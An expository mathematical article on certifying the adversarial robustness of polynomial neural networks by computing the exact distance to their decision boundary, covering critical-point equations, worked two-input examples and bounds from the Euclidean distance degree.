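# Certifying the robustness of polynomial neural networks by the distance to their decision boundary

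## What is a polynomial network, and what is being certified?

A polynomial neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using only addition and multiplication, so every output is a polynomial in the input. Certifying the network's robustness at a given input means proving that no change to the input below a stated size can change the prediction. The inputs at which the prediction changes form the decision boundary, and in a polynomial network they satisfy a polynomial equation. The distance from an input to this boundary is the size of the smallest change that can alter the prediction. In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) propose to compute that distance exactly using algebraic geometry, the study of the solution sets of polynomial equations. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, was titled *Algebraic Robustness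 Verification of Neural Networks*.

### Logits and the robustness radius

A classifier assigns an input to one of $k$ classes. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

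An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to change the prediction. The robustness radius at an input is the largest Euclidean distance within which no change to the input changes the predicted class. Certifying an input at radius $\epsilon$ means proving that its robustness radius is at least $\epsilon$. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in terms of the margin. A network is robust at an input if the smallest margin over all permitted perturbations is positive.

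A large robustness radius means that the prediction is stable, but it may still be wrong. For example, a network that classifies a picture of a cat as a dog can have a large radius at that picture.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Much of the verification literature lets each coordinate change independently by up to $\epsilon$, so the permitted inputs form a box, whereas Euclidean distance gives a ball. The corners of a box of half-width $\epsilon$ are $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ from its centre, where $n$ is the number of input coordinates, so a Euclidean certificate of radius $r$ covers any box of half-width below $r/\sqrt{n}$, a limit that shrinks as $n$ grows.

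### Failing to find an attack and proving that none exists

Testing robustness by attacking the network takes little computation. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, starts near the input, repeatedly steps in a direction that lowers the margin, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the permitted region. If it finds an input with a different prediction, the network is not robust over that region, and the robustness radius is at most the distance to that input. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because the margin can have many local minima and the search may have ended at one where the prediction is unchanged.

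*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this gap with 26 small models trained both to misclassify certain planted points near chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. It then attacks the models with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Of 260 planted points, 206 were real counterexamples that every attack missed.

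In the two models where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from correctly classified inputs, although the permitted perturbation was 0.2 in one model and 0.5 in the other. The planted points are therefore very close to the decision boundary, and a search can easily miss them. These results show that a strong attack can fail even when a counterexample exists. They don't show how often ordinary training produces such points, because Zhou and colleagues trained the models to have them.

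A verifier is a program that tries to supply the missing proof. For a given network, input and radius, it returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it settles every input and so certifies every robust one. Neither property is very useful alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that an attack search counts as complete if it returns "robust" whenever it finds no attack, because a robust input has no attack to find. Such a search is not sound, because it can miss an attack that exists.

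Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in the permitted region. A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes the guarantee of incomplete methods as one-sided.

Both words describe a method on paper, and the code that implements it can have bugs. On one SoundnessBench model with nine hidden counterexamples, the widely used verifier α,β-CROWN certified all nine inputs as robust when run with one of its two search strategies. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a software library that silently treated two settings of a pooling layer as equal, and the library's developers have since fixed it. The annual verification competition has adopted a version of the test. In *The 6th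 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench instance has a counterexample, so any claim that one is robust probably indicates a bug.

### Networks that raise to a power

A fully connected network alternates between affine maps and activation functions. An affine map multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. An activation function then acts on each number separately. Alexandr and colleagues mainly study the activation $t \mapsto t^d$, with the same whole number $d$ in every hidden layer and no activation after the last affine map.

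The notation $(n, h, k)$ describes a network with $n$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ units and $k$ logits. Its logit for class $j$ is

$$f_j(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} v_{ji}\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)^d + c_j ,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, and $v_{ji}$ and $c_j$ are the weights and bias of the output layer. Subtracting two logits gives the boundary polynomial $B$ for those two classes. For a network with one hidden layer, $B$ is again a weighted sum of $h$ powers of linear expressions, plus a constant.

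A deeper network has architecture $(n, h_1, \dots, h_s, k)$, with $s$ hidden layers. The first hidden layer raises linear expressions to the power $d$, so its outputs have degree at most $d$. The second forms weighted sums of these outputs, which doesn't increase the degree, and then raises the sums to the power $d$, which multiplies the degree by $d$. After $s$ hidden layers the degree is at most $d^s$, and the final affine map doesn't increase it. With three hidden layers, for example, the degree is at most 8 for $d = 2$ and 27 for $d = 3$. The degree can be lower than $d^s$ because weights can be zero and leading terms can cancel.

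If all the biases are zero, every term of every output has exactly the degree that this count gives. This is true of the convolutional networks in *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025), which have no biases. Brightening or dimming an image by a constant factor in such a network multiplies all logits by the same positive number, so it can't change the prediction.

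### Where such networks occur

Most deployed networks are not polynomial. Shahverdi and colleagues note that standard activation functions are not polynomials, and name the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max\{t,0\}$. ReLU is zero on half the number line, while a polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two other common choices, level off for large inputs, which no non-constant polynomial does. One can replace such a function with a polynomial approximation, but a certificate for the new network covers the original only if one also bounds the difference between their outputs.

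Image recognition supplies one family of exceptions. A general polynomial in the pixels of an image has far too many coefficients to learn: for the 27,648 numbers in a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, a single quadratic has about 382 million. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, work with a factorised form that avoids this. It starts from a list of linear functions of the input $z$ and updates it by

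$$x^{(m)} = (W_m^{\top} z) * x^{(m-1)} + x^{(m-1)} ,$$

where $*$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The number of parameters now grows only linearly with the degree. These networks have no activation function at all, and each step multiplies by one more linear factor, so $N$ steps give degree $N$ where $s$ layers of powers would give $d^s$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results for the family on large-scale face recognition, though that was in 2022 and says little about its standing today.

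Transformer models use attention to weigh the parts of an input against one another. Standard attention is not polynomial because it passes its similarity scores through a softmax, which involves exponentials. Lightning self-attention, which Alexandr and colleagues examine numerically, omits the softmax and computes $VX(X^{\top}AX)$ from an input matrix $X$ and weight matrices $V$ and $A$. Since $X$ appears three times in the product, every entry of the result is a cubic polynomial in the entries of $X$.

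A more practical reason to use polynomials is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Widely used schemes offer addition and multiplication as their basic operations, which can compute a square directly but not a ReLU.

### An example with two inputs

A network small enough to expand by hand shows what the geometry looks like. It comes from Alexandr and colleagues and has architecture $(2,2,2)$ with $d=2$: two inputs, two hidden units that square, and two classes. Before squaring, the hidden units compute

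$$p = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad q = 3x_1 + x_2 + 1 .$$

The output layer combines the squares with weights $(2,1)$ and bias 2 for the first class, and with weights $(1,2)$ and bias 1 for the second:

$$f_1 = 2p^2 + q^2 + 2 = 11x_1^2 + 14x_1x_2 + 9x_2^2 + 6x_1 + 2x_2 + 3,$$

$$f_2 = p^2 + 2q^2 + 1 = 19x_1^2 + 16x_1x_2 + 6x_2^2 + 12x_1 + 4x_2 + 3.$$

Most of this disappears on subtraction. The boundary polynomial is

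$$B = f_1 - f_2 = (x_1+2x_2)^2 - (3x_1+x_2+1)^2 + 1 = -8x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2^2 - 6x_1 - 2x_2 .$$

The network predicts the first class where $B$ is positive and the second where $B$ is negative. The classes tie where $B=0$, which is the hyperbola $q^2 - p^2 = 1$ in the slanted coordinates $p$ and $q$. The first class occupies the band between the two branches, and the second occupies the two regions beyond them. The origin lies on the curve, since both logits equal 3 there.

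At the input $(0,1)$ the logits are 14 and 13, so the network predicts the first class. If an attacker varies only $x_2$, then $B = 3x_2^2 - 2x_2$, and the logits first tie at $x_2 = 2/3$, a distance of $1/3$ from the input. A search along this line within a distance of 0.3 finds no tie, but the input is not robust at 0.3 because varying only $x_1$ produces a tie at about $x_1 = 0.112$. This distance is only an upper bound on the robustness radius, since changing both coordinates may reach the decision boundary sooner. A certificate has to rule out ties within its radius in every direction, which means finding the nearest point on the whole boundary.

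The set of points where a single polynomial is zero is called a hypersurface. With two inputs it is usually a curve, as here, and with three a surface. It can also have no real points. If the weights on the two hidden units were $(2,2)$ for the first class and $(1,1)$ for the second, then $B$ would be $p^2 + q^2 + 1$, which is positive at every real input. The prediction would then never change, and the robustness radius would be infinite.

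The equation $p^2 + q^2 + 1 = 0$ still has solutions if the coordinates may be complex numbers, which have the form $a + bi$ with $a$ and $b$ real and $i^2 = -1$. The hyperbola's equation, $B = 0$, also has non-real solutions. On the line $q = 0$, which runs between the hyperbola's branches, it reduces to $p^2 = -1$, so $p = i$ or $p = -i$. The first value corresponds to $x_1 = -(2+i)/5$ and $x_2 = (1+3i)/5$. No image or measurement has these coordinates, so no attacker can submit them. Algebraists include complex solutions because the number of solutions then varies less from case to case. For example, on the line $q = c$, with $c$ real, the equation becomes $p^2 = c^2 - 1$. This has two real solutions if $|c| > 1$ and none if $|c| < 1$, but in both cases it has two distinct complex solutions, counting real numbers as complex.

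The only exceptions are $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, where the line touches the hyperbola and the two solutions merge into one. A statement holds "generically" if it is true for all choices except those that satisfy some extra polynomial equation, here $c^2 - 1 = 0$. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a value drawn from a continuous distribution avoids them with probability one.

The same word applies to the network's parameters. With everything else in the example fixed, $B = 0$ is a hyperbola for every pair of output biases except equal ones. If the biases are equal the constant 1 drops out, and

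$$B = p^2 - q^2 = (-2x_1 + x_2 - 1)(4x_1 + 3x_2 + 1),$$

whose zero set is a pair of crossing lines. Exceptions of this kind are rare among random numbers and much less rare among numbers that people choose or round. In their next example Alexandr and colleagues change a few of the biases to other small integers, make the two output biases equal, and get just such a pair of lines.

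## How does the distance to the decision boundary give a robustness radius?

If the nearest point of the decision boundary is at distance $\gamma$ from an input $\xi$, every input closer than $\gamma$ gets the same prediction as $\xi$. To see why, suppose the network predicts class $c$ at $\xi$ and a different class at another input $x$. The margin of class $c$ is then positive at $\xi$ and negative at $x$. Since polynomials are continuous, the margin is zero somewhere on the straight line between them. At that point class $c$ ties with another class for the highest logit, so the point is on the decision boundary and at least $\gamma$ away from $\xi$. Since $x$ is farther from $\xi$ than this point is, its distance from $\xi$ is more than $\gamma$.

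Once the distance $\gamma$ to the decision boundary is known, checking robustness at any radius $\epsilon$ only requires comparing $\epsilon$ with $\gamma$. A verifier that bounds the margin over a ball of fixed radius $\epsilon$ has to run again when $\epsilon$ changes.

$\gamma$ understates the robustness in the unusual case where logits tie without changing order. In the two-input example, if the output weights are $(2,1)$ for the first class and $(1,1)$ for the second, and the biases are equal, the boundary polynomial is $p^2$. The first class has the larger logit everywhere except on the line $p=0$, where the two classes tie. No perturbation gives the second class the larger logit, yet the distance to the line is finite. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, treat a tied input as one whose classification can't be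 trusted, and under that convention $\gamma$ is exactly the robustness radius. If only actual changes of class count, a certificate based on $\gamma$ is still sound but may give too small a radius in cases like this.

### One projection problem for each rival

To project a point onto a set is to find the nearest point of the set. Call every class other than $c$ a rival. For each rival $c'$, Alexandr and colleagues pose the problem

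$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \|x-\xi\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & f_{c'}(x)-f_c(x)=0,\\
& f_i(x)-f_c(x)\le 0 \quad\text{for every other class } i .
\end{aligned}$$

Minimizing the squared distance gives the same nearest point as minimizing the distance, and the squared distance is a polynomial. The equation makes $c$ and $c'$ tie. The inequalities ensure that no other class scores higher, because a tie for second place doesn't change the predicted class. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ such problems, and $\gamma$ is the smallest of the distances they give. With only two classes, there are no inequalities.

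The problem places no other limits on $x$. Real images have pixel values in a fixed range, usually stored as whole numbers, so the nearest boundary point may not be a valid image. Brau and colleagues observe that leaving these limits out can only shorten the distance, so the result is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation an attacker could submit.

### The equations that a nearest point satisfies

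Consider first the tie between $c$ and $c'$ alone, and write $B=f_c-f_{c'}$. The gradient $\nabla B$ is the list of partial derivatives of $B$. Wherever it isn't zero on the hypersurface $B=0$, it is perpendicular to the hypersurface. Now suppose $x$ is the nearest point to $\xi$. If the line from $\xi$ to $x$ met the hypersurface at a slant, a small step along the hypersurface would shorten it. The line must therefore be perpendicular to the hypersurface, which makes $x-\xi$ a multiple of the gradient:

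$$x-\xi=\lambda\,\nabla B(x),\qquad B(x)=0 .$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The first equation gives one equation per coordinate, so the system has $n+1$ equations in $n+1$ unknowns, the $n$ coordinates of $x$ and $\lambda$. If the logits are polynomials, all the equations are polynomial. A solution with $\nabla B(x)\neq 0$ is a critical point. If the nearest point is a smooth point of the hypersurface, it is a critical point, but the equations also hold at local maxima of the distance along the hypersurface and at some points that are neither local maxima nor local minima.

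The sign of $\lambda$ rules out some of these. $B$ is positive at the input because the network predicts class $c$ there. It stays positive along the segment from the input until the nearest point, since an earlier zero would be a closer tie. The gradient at the nearest point therefore points back towards the input, and $\lambda$ is negative. Brau and colleagues use the same argument to prove a version of this for smooth classifiers at inputs close to the boundary.

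Inequalities require the more general Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which introduce another multiplier $\mu_i$ for each remaining class $i$. Besides the constraints of the problem itself, a solution has to satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
x-\xi+\lambda\,\nabla(f_{c'}-f_c)(x)+\sum_{i\ne c,c'}\mu_i\,\nabla(f_i-f_c)(x)&=0,\\
\mu_i\,\bigl(f_i(x)-f_c(x)\bigr)&=0,\\
\mu_i&\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line, known as complementary slackness, requires $\mu_i$ to be zero if class $i$ is strictly below the tied pair, because its inequality doesn't restrict small steps. If class $i$ joins the tie, $\mu_i$ may be positive. The solution can then be at a corner where three classes meet, and the line from the input to the solution need not be perpendicular to any of the hypersurfaces. When every $\mu_i$ is zero, the first line reduces to the Lagrange equation above.

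Both sets of conditions need some regularity at the solution. For a single equation, a nonzero $\nabla B$ there is enough. A nearest point where the gradient is zero is singular and can fail to satisfy the conditions, so a method based on them has to treat singular points separately.

### Dropping the inequalities

The KKT system has $n$ equations from the gradients, one from the tie and $k-2$ from complementary slackness, for a total of $n+k-1$ equations in as many unknowns. Its solutions must then be checked against the inequalities. Alexandr and colleagues consider solving this system computationally prohibitive in practice, so they drop the inequalities, which leaves $n+1$ Lagrange equations for each rival.

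For a classifier of 28-by-28-pixel digits with ten classes, this reduces the count only from 793 to 785. But it also avoids the $2^8=256$ combinations that arise because each of the eight slackness equations can hold in two ways. Removing these equations also lowers Bézout's bound on the number of isolated complex solutions, which is the product of the equations' degrees. If the logits have degree $D$, each slackness equation has degree up to $D+1$ and multiplies the bound by its degree. For quadratic logits and ten classes, the eight equations multiply it by up to $3^8=6561$.

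Dropping constraints enlarges the set over which one minimises, so the resulting distance $\tilde\gamma$ can't exceed $\gamma$ and is therefore safe to use for certification. By Proposition 2.1 of Alexandr and colleagues, $\tilde\gamma=\gamma$ if the logits are continuous and class $c$ alone has the largest logit at $\xi$.

To prove this, let $x^*$ be the nearest point to $\xi$ at which class $c$ ties with any rival, whether or not the tie is for first place. Its distance from $\xi$ is $\tilde\gamma$. Suppose that some third class $\ell$ has a higher logit at $x^*$ than the tied pair. Move from $\xi$ to $x^*$ along the segment

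$$x(t)=(1-t)\,\xi+t\,x^*,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

and follow the difference $g(t)=f_c(x(t))-f_\ell(x(t))$. It is positive at $t=0$, because class $c$ is the unique winner at the input, and negative at $t=1$, because $\ell$ beats $c$ at $x^*$. Since $g$ is continuous, it is zero at some $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. There class $c$ ties with $\ell$, at distance $t\,\tilde\gamma$ from the input, which is less than $\tilde\gamma$. But $x^*$ was the nearest tie of any kind, so this is a contradiction. No third class can beat the pair at $x^*$, which means that $x^*$ is on the decision boundary and $\gamma\le\tilde\gamma$. If no tie exists anywhere, both distances are infinite.

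The equality concerns the minimum over all rivals and can fail for a single one. Consider a classifier on a line with logits

$$f_1=2,\qquad f_2=x,\qquad f_3=2x .$$

At $x=0$ the first class wins. It ties with the second at $x=2$, where the third class has logit 4 and beats both. The problem for the second class therefore has no solution with the inequalities, but gives a distance of 2 without them. This error doesn't affect the radius because the third class ties with the first at $x=1$, so the smallest distance is 1 in both versions. A program that solved the problem only for the runner-up class, or for only a few rivals, could overestimate the radius.

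The assumption of a unique winner excludes little, because an input where two classes tie for first place is already on the decision boundary and both distances are zero. However, $c$ must be the class the network predicts, even when that prediction is wrong. In the same example, suppose the correct label at $x=0$ is class 2 and we set $c=2$. Classes 2 and 3 tie at $x=0$, below class 1, so the version without inequalities gives a distance of zero. With the inequalities, class 2 has no boundary anywhere, so the distance is infinite.

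Brau and colleagues give essentially the same reduction for any continuous classifier. For each rival class, they consider how far the input has to move before the rival's logit is at least as high as that of class $c$, and they prove that the smallest of these distances is the distance to the nearest input with a different classification. The reduction therefore doesn't depend on polynomials, but in the next step they make it possible to find every solution of the remaining equations.

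### The nearest point in the running example

The two-input network with boundary polynomial $B=f_1-f_2=-8x_1^2-2x_1x_2+3x_2^2-6x_1-2x_2$ has logits 35 and 55 at the input $\xi=(-2,0)$, which Alexandr and colleagues also use. The network therefore predicts the second class. The input lies beyond one branch of the hyperbola $B=0$.

With two inputs one can remove $\lambda$ by hand. The vector $x-\xi=(x_1+2,\;x_2)$ is a multiple of the gradient exactly when

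$$(x_1+2)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial x_2}-x_2\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial x_1}=0 .$$

Inserting the derivatives and dividing by $-2$ gives a second quadratic equation:

$$C=x_1^2-11x_1x_2-x_2^2+3x_1-9x_2+2=0 .$$

The critical points are the common solutions of $B=0$ and $C=0$. For this input the difference of the two polynomials happens to factor:

$$C-B=(3x_1+x_2+2)(3x_1-4x_2+1) .$$

Every critical point is therefore on one of two lines. Substituting the first line into $B=0$ gives $(5x_2-2)^2=0$, which has a double root at $x_2=0.4$, so two critical points coincide there. Substituting the second line gives $25x_2^2+4x_2-2=0$, which has two real solutions. The table lists all four critical points, with $\lambda$ defined so that it must be negative at the nearest point.

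| Critical point | Distance from $(-2,0)$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| $(-0.832,\,-0.374)$ | 1.2265 | $-0.145$ |
| $(-0.8,\,0.4)$, counted twice | 1.265 | $-0.2$ |
| $(-0.048,\,0.214)$ | 1.964 | $0.345$ |

The smallest distance, about 1.2265, is the robustness radius, so a radius of 1.2 is certified. A radius of 1.25 fails because the network predicts the first class at $(-0.82,-0.38)$, a point just beyond the nearest tie and about 1.240 from the input. The logits there are 10.38 and 10.27.

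The last point in the table has the wrong sign of $\lambda$ because it is on the far branch of the hyperbola, and the straight line from the input to it crosses the near branch first. The other two points are both on the near branch and have the right sign, so they can only be told apart by comparing their distances.

### How a local search overstates the radius

A search that moves along the near branch in small steps, each reducing the distance to $(-2,0)$, can miss the nearest point. The branch contains the points $(-1,\,-0.816)$ and $(-1,\,0.816)$, both about 1.291 from the input. Starting from the first, the search reaches the nearest point. Starting from the second, it moves down towards $(-0.8,\,0.4)$ and stalls there, because the slope of the distance along the curve falls to zero. It then returns a distance of 1.265. Using that as the robustness radius would certify the network at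 radius 1.25, where it isn't robust.

The distance levels off where the search stalls but keeps falling on the other side, so this point isn't a local minimum and a longer step might carry the search past it. For other inputs, the search can stop at a true local minimum that isn't the closest point. From $(-3,0)$, the near branch has two local minima, at about $(-1.23,\,1.18)$ with distance 2.128 and at about $(-1.01,\,-0.84)$ with distance 2.160. The distance rises between them, so a search that starts on the wrong side and only goes downhill returns 2.160 instead of 2.128.

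DeepFool, a fast practical attack, replaces each logit difference with a linear approximation, moves to where the approximation predicts a tie, and repeats until the class changes. Brau and colleagues point out that this guarantees a different prediction but not the smallest perturbation that produces one. Other practical attacks use different methods but have the same weakness.

Brau and colleagues' own method follows the gradient at the input in a straight line until it hits the boundary. In the running example the gradient at $(-2,0)$ is $(26,2)$, and the line in that direction reaches the boundary after about 1.257, again more than 1.25. Because this length can exceed the true distance, they divide it by a factor $\rho$ before using it as a certificate. They prove that for inputs close enough to the boundary, the length is at most $\rho$ times the true distance, where $\rho$ can be chosen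 between $\sqrt2$ and 2. A smaller $\rho$ gives a tighter bound, but the bound then holds only for inputs closer to the boundary. With $\rho=2$ the method would certify at most 0.63 here, about half the true radius, and only if the input were close enough for the bound to hold.

### Why the list of critical points must be complete

Solving polynomial equations can replace local search. If the nearest point is smooth, it must be one of the critical points, so we can find it by solving for all of them, discarding the non-real solutions and taking the closest real one. *Sampling real algebraic varieties for topological data analysis* (2018) uses the same final step to find points on real solution sets. Its method produces finitely many candidates, and the closest real candidate is the global minimum.

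Leaving out one candidate can make the certificate wrong. If the list for $(-2,0)$ lacked its first entry, the smallest remaining distance would be 1.265, and the error could not be detected from the other three entries because they all solve the equations exactly. A verifier therefore needs either an independent count of the expected solutions or a solver guaranteed to find them all.

A complete list of critical points can also show that the boundary has no real points. If the real part of a hypersurface isn't empty, it may consist of several separate pieces, as the hyperbola does, and each piece has a point nearest to the input. If that point is smooth, it is a real critical point. So if the list contains no real critical points and the boundary has no real singular points, the boundary has no real points. *Numerically computing real points on algebraic sets* (2011) uses critical points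 of the distance in this way to find at least one point on every connected piece of a real solution set. In the running example, the near branch has two distinct critical points and the far branch has one.

If the complex hypersurface has no singular points and the complete list of critical points contains no real ones, the two classes never tie at a real input. For example, the boundary polynomial $p^2+q^2+1$ has only non-real critical points, whichever real input the distance is measured from. The algorithm of Alexandr and colleagues starts with an infinite radius and lowers it whenever a rival class yields a nearer real solution, so a rival with no real ties leaves the radius unchanged. If no rival has real ties, the radius correctly remains infinite. An incomplete list cannot rule out real ties, since a missing solution may be real.

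## What does the Euclidean distance degree count?

A verifier needs an independent count of critical points to check whether its list is complete, and the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, provides that count. Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, define it as the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic input. For a tie between two classes, these points are the complex solutions of the Lagrange equations, $x-\xi=\lambda\,\nabla B(x)$ and $B(x)=0$, with $\nabla B(x)\neq 0$.

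A dimension count shows why the number is finite. Each smooth point of the hypersurface is critical only for the inputs on the line perpendicular to the hypersurface at that point. The smooth points form a set of dimension $n-1$, so the pairs of a smooth point and an input for which it is critical form a set of dimension $n$. The input space also has dimension $n$, so a generic input belongs to only finitely many pairs. Draisma and colleagues prove that this number is the same for every generic input.

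### Counting on three curves

On the unit circle $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$, the gradient at $x$ is $2x$, so a critical point must be a multiple of the input $\xi$. Only two multiples are on the circle, $\xi/\|\xi\|$ and $-\xi/\|\xi\|$, and allowing complex coordinates adds no others, so the circle has ED degree 2.

Every point of the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$ has the form $(t,t^2)$, and its squared distance from the input is $(t-\xi_1)^2+(t^2-\xi_2)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

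$$2t^3+(1-2\xi_2)\,t-\xi_1=0 .$$

A cubic has three complex roots, so the parabola has ED degree 3.

An ellipse that isn't a circle has ED degree 4. Lindberg, Monin and Rose (2023), in *The algebraic degree of sparse polynomial optimization*, compute the four critical points for the ellipse $4x_1^2-x_1x_2+2x_2^2=1$ and the input $(1,1)$. Two are real. The nearest point of the ellipse is about $(0.386,\,0.556)$, at distance 0.758, and the farthest is about $(-0.305,\,-0.642)$, at distance 2.097. The other two are complex conjugates, one of them roughly $(-0.14-1.63i,\;2.34-0.60i)$.

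The definition includes such points because, as with the lines that cross the hyperbola, only the complex count is stable. For an input $(0,\xi_2)$ on the axis of the parabola, the cubic gives $t=0$ or $t^2=\xi_2-\tfrac12$, so three solutions are real if $\xi_2>\tfrac12$ and only one is otherwise. Counting complex solutions gives three for every $\xi_2$ except $\tfrac12$. A program that has found one real solution can't use the real count to determine whether two more exist, but it can stop once it has found three complex solutions.

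### What the count leaves out

Alexandr and colleagues state that the number of complex critical points is at most the ED degree, with equality if the input is generic. This bound fails when the boundary is a circle and the input is its centre, because every point of the circle is then critical. A network with two hidden units that compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ has such a boundary if its output weights make the logit difference $1-x_1^2-x_2^2$. The bound does hold for isolated critical points, meaning those with no other critical points arbitrarily close to them. When the input is the centre of the circle, there are no isolated critical points, so a solver whose guarantee covers only isolated solutions may return nothing.

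The ED degree also leaves out singular points, and one of them may be the nearest point. The curve $x_2^2=x_1^3$ has a cusp at the origin, where its gradient is zero. *A Galois-Theoretic Complexity Measure for Solving Systems of Algebraic Equations* (Duff, 2025) gives the ED degree of such a curve as 4. From the input $(-1,0)$, the nearest point is the cusp, since $x_1$ is never negative on the real curve, and none of the four critical points is real. The same is true for all real inputs close to $(-1,0)$. A verifier that found all four critical points but ignored the cusp would wrongly conclude that the two classes never tie.

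A repeated factor in $B$ causes a related failure. If $B=p^2$ for a linear expression $p$, the gradient of $B$ is zero along the whole line $p=0$, so the equations have no admissible solution, even though the line has ED degree 1. Replacing $B$ by $p$ fixes this, and in general one has to remove repeated factors before counting.

### A bound from the degree and the number of inputs

For a hypersurface of degree $D$ in $n$ variables, Draisma and colleagues prove that

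$$\text{ED degree}\;\le\; D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i .$$

This bound is $D^2$ for a curve in the plane and $2n$ for a hypersurface of degree 2. *Beyond Linear Algebra* (2021) derives it by intersecting the hypersurface, which has degree $D$, with the set of all $x$ at which $x-\xi$ and $\nabla B(x)$ are parallel, whether or not $x$ is on the hypersurface. This set is usually a curve, of degree at most $1+(D-1)+\dots+(D-1)^{n-1}$. Bézout's theorem bounds the number of intersection points by the product of the two degrees. In the two-input example, the curve $C=0$ and the hyperbola $B=0$ both had degree 2, which gives four points.

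For $D\ge2$, applying Bézout's theorem directly to the $n+1$ Lagrange equations gives the much weaker bound $D^{n+1}$. Each equation has degree at most $D$, since multiplying $\nabla B$ by $\lambda$ raises its degree by one.

| Degree $D$ | Inputs $n$ | Bound on the ED degree | Bézout number $D^{n+1}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 81 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,069 | 177,147 |
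| 4 | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 10 | 118,096 | 4,194,304 |

The excess comes from solutions at infinity, which the Lagrange equations have for any coefficients of $B$. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, and $D=2$, the ED degree is at most 1,568, while the Bézout number is about $2\times10^{236}$. With $D=3$, the bound on the ED degree is about $3\times10^{236}$, so a solver could not enumerate that many critical points even if it skipped the solutions at infinity.

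Some curves reach the bound. *Polynomial Equations* (2022) works through the quartic $x_1^4+x_2^4=1$ with the input $(2,\,1.4)$. A computer algebra system returns 16 complex solutions, the maximum for $D=4$ and $n=2$, and only two of them are real. The circle has 2 complex solutions and the parabola has 3, both below the bound of 4, because of how these curves behave at infinity.

### The isotropic quadric

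Write $B_D$ for the part of $B$ that has degree exactly $D$. Far from the origin this part dominates, so the hypersurface approaches infinity along the directions $v\neq0$ with $B_D(v)=0$, including complex ones. The isotropic quadric is the set of directions with

$$v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2=0 .$$

A nonzero vector can have squared length zero if its entries are complex, but not if they are all real. For example, $(1,i)$ has squared length $1+i^2=0$. Such a vector is perpendicular to itself, so it can be both perpendicular and tangent to a surface at the same point.

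A hypersurface attains the bound if, over the complex numbers, it has no singular points, the set $B_D=0$ has no singular directions, and this set is nowhere tangent to the isotropic quadric. Draisma and colleagues call the last two conditions, which are the conditions at infinity, transversality. Generic polynomials of degree $D$ satisfy all three. With two inputs, the isotropic quadric consists of the directions $(1,i)$ and $(1,-i)$, and the conditions at infinity hold exactly when $B_D$ has $D$ different zero directions and neither $(1,i)$ nor $(1,-i)$ is among them.

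For the circle $B_2=x_1^2+x_2^2$, so its two directions at infinity are exactly the isotropic ones. The effect is visible in the equation that makes $x-\xi$ parallel to the gradient:

$$(x_1-\xi_1)\,x_2-(x_2-\xi_2)\,x_1=\xi_2x_1-\xi_1x_2=0 .$$

The quadratic terms cancel, so the equation describes a line, which meets the circle in two points rather than the four possible for two conics. For the ellipse $x_1^2+bx_2^2=1$ with $b\neq1$, the same calculation leaves the term $(b-1)x_1x_2$, so the equation is quadratic and there are again four solutions.

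The two extra solutions go to infinity as the ellipse approaches a circle. With $b=1.01$ and the input $(1,1)$, they are non-real points whose coordinates have absolute value about 142, although the real ellipse fits inside a circle of radius 1. Halving $b-1$ roughly doubles these absolute values. When $b$ reaches 1, the two points are at infinity, in the directions $(1,i)$ and $(1,-i)$.

The parabola fails the condition on $B_D$ because $B_D = -x_1^2$ has a repeated zero direction, and one of its four solutions is at infinity. The hyperbola of the two-input network satisfies all the conditions, which is consistent with the ED degree of 4 that Alexandr and colleagues computed. Equal output biases produce a pair of lines that cross at a singular point, and the ED degree is 2, one for each line.

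Changing a single coefficient can create or remove a tangency. Draisma and colleagues give the example of the hypersurface $x_1x_4-x_2x_3-x_1-1=0$, which has ED degree 4. Replacing $x_1x_4$ by $2x_1x_4$ raises the ED degree to 8, the maximum for a hypersurface of degree 2 in four variables.

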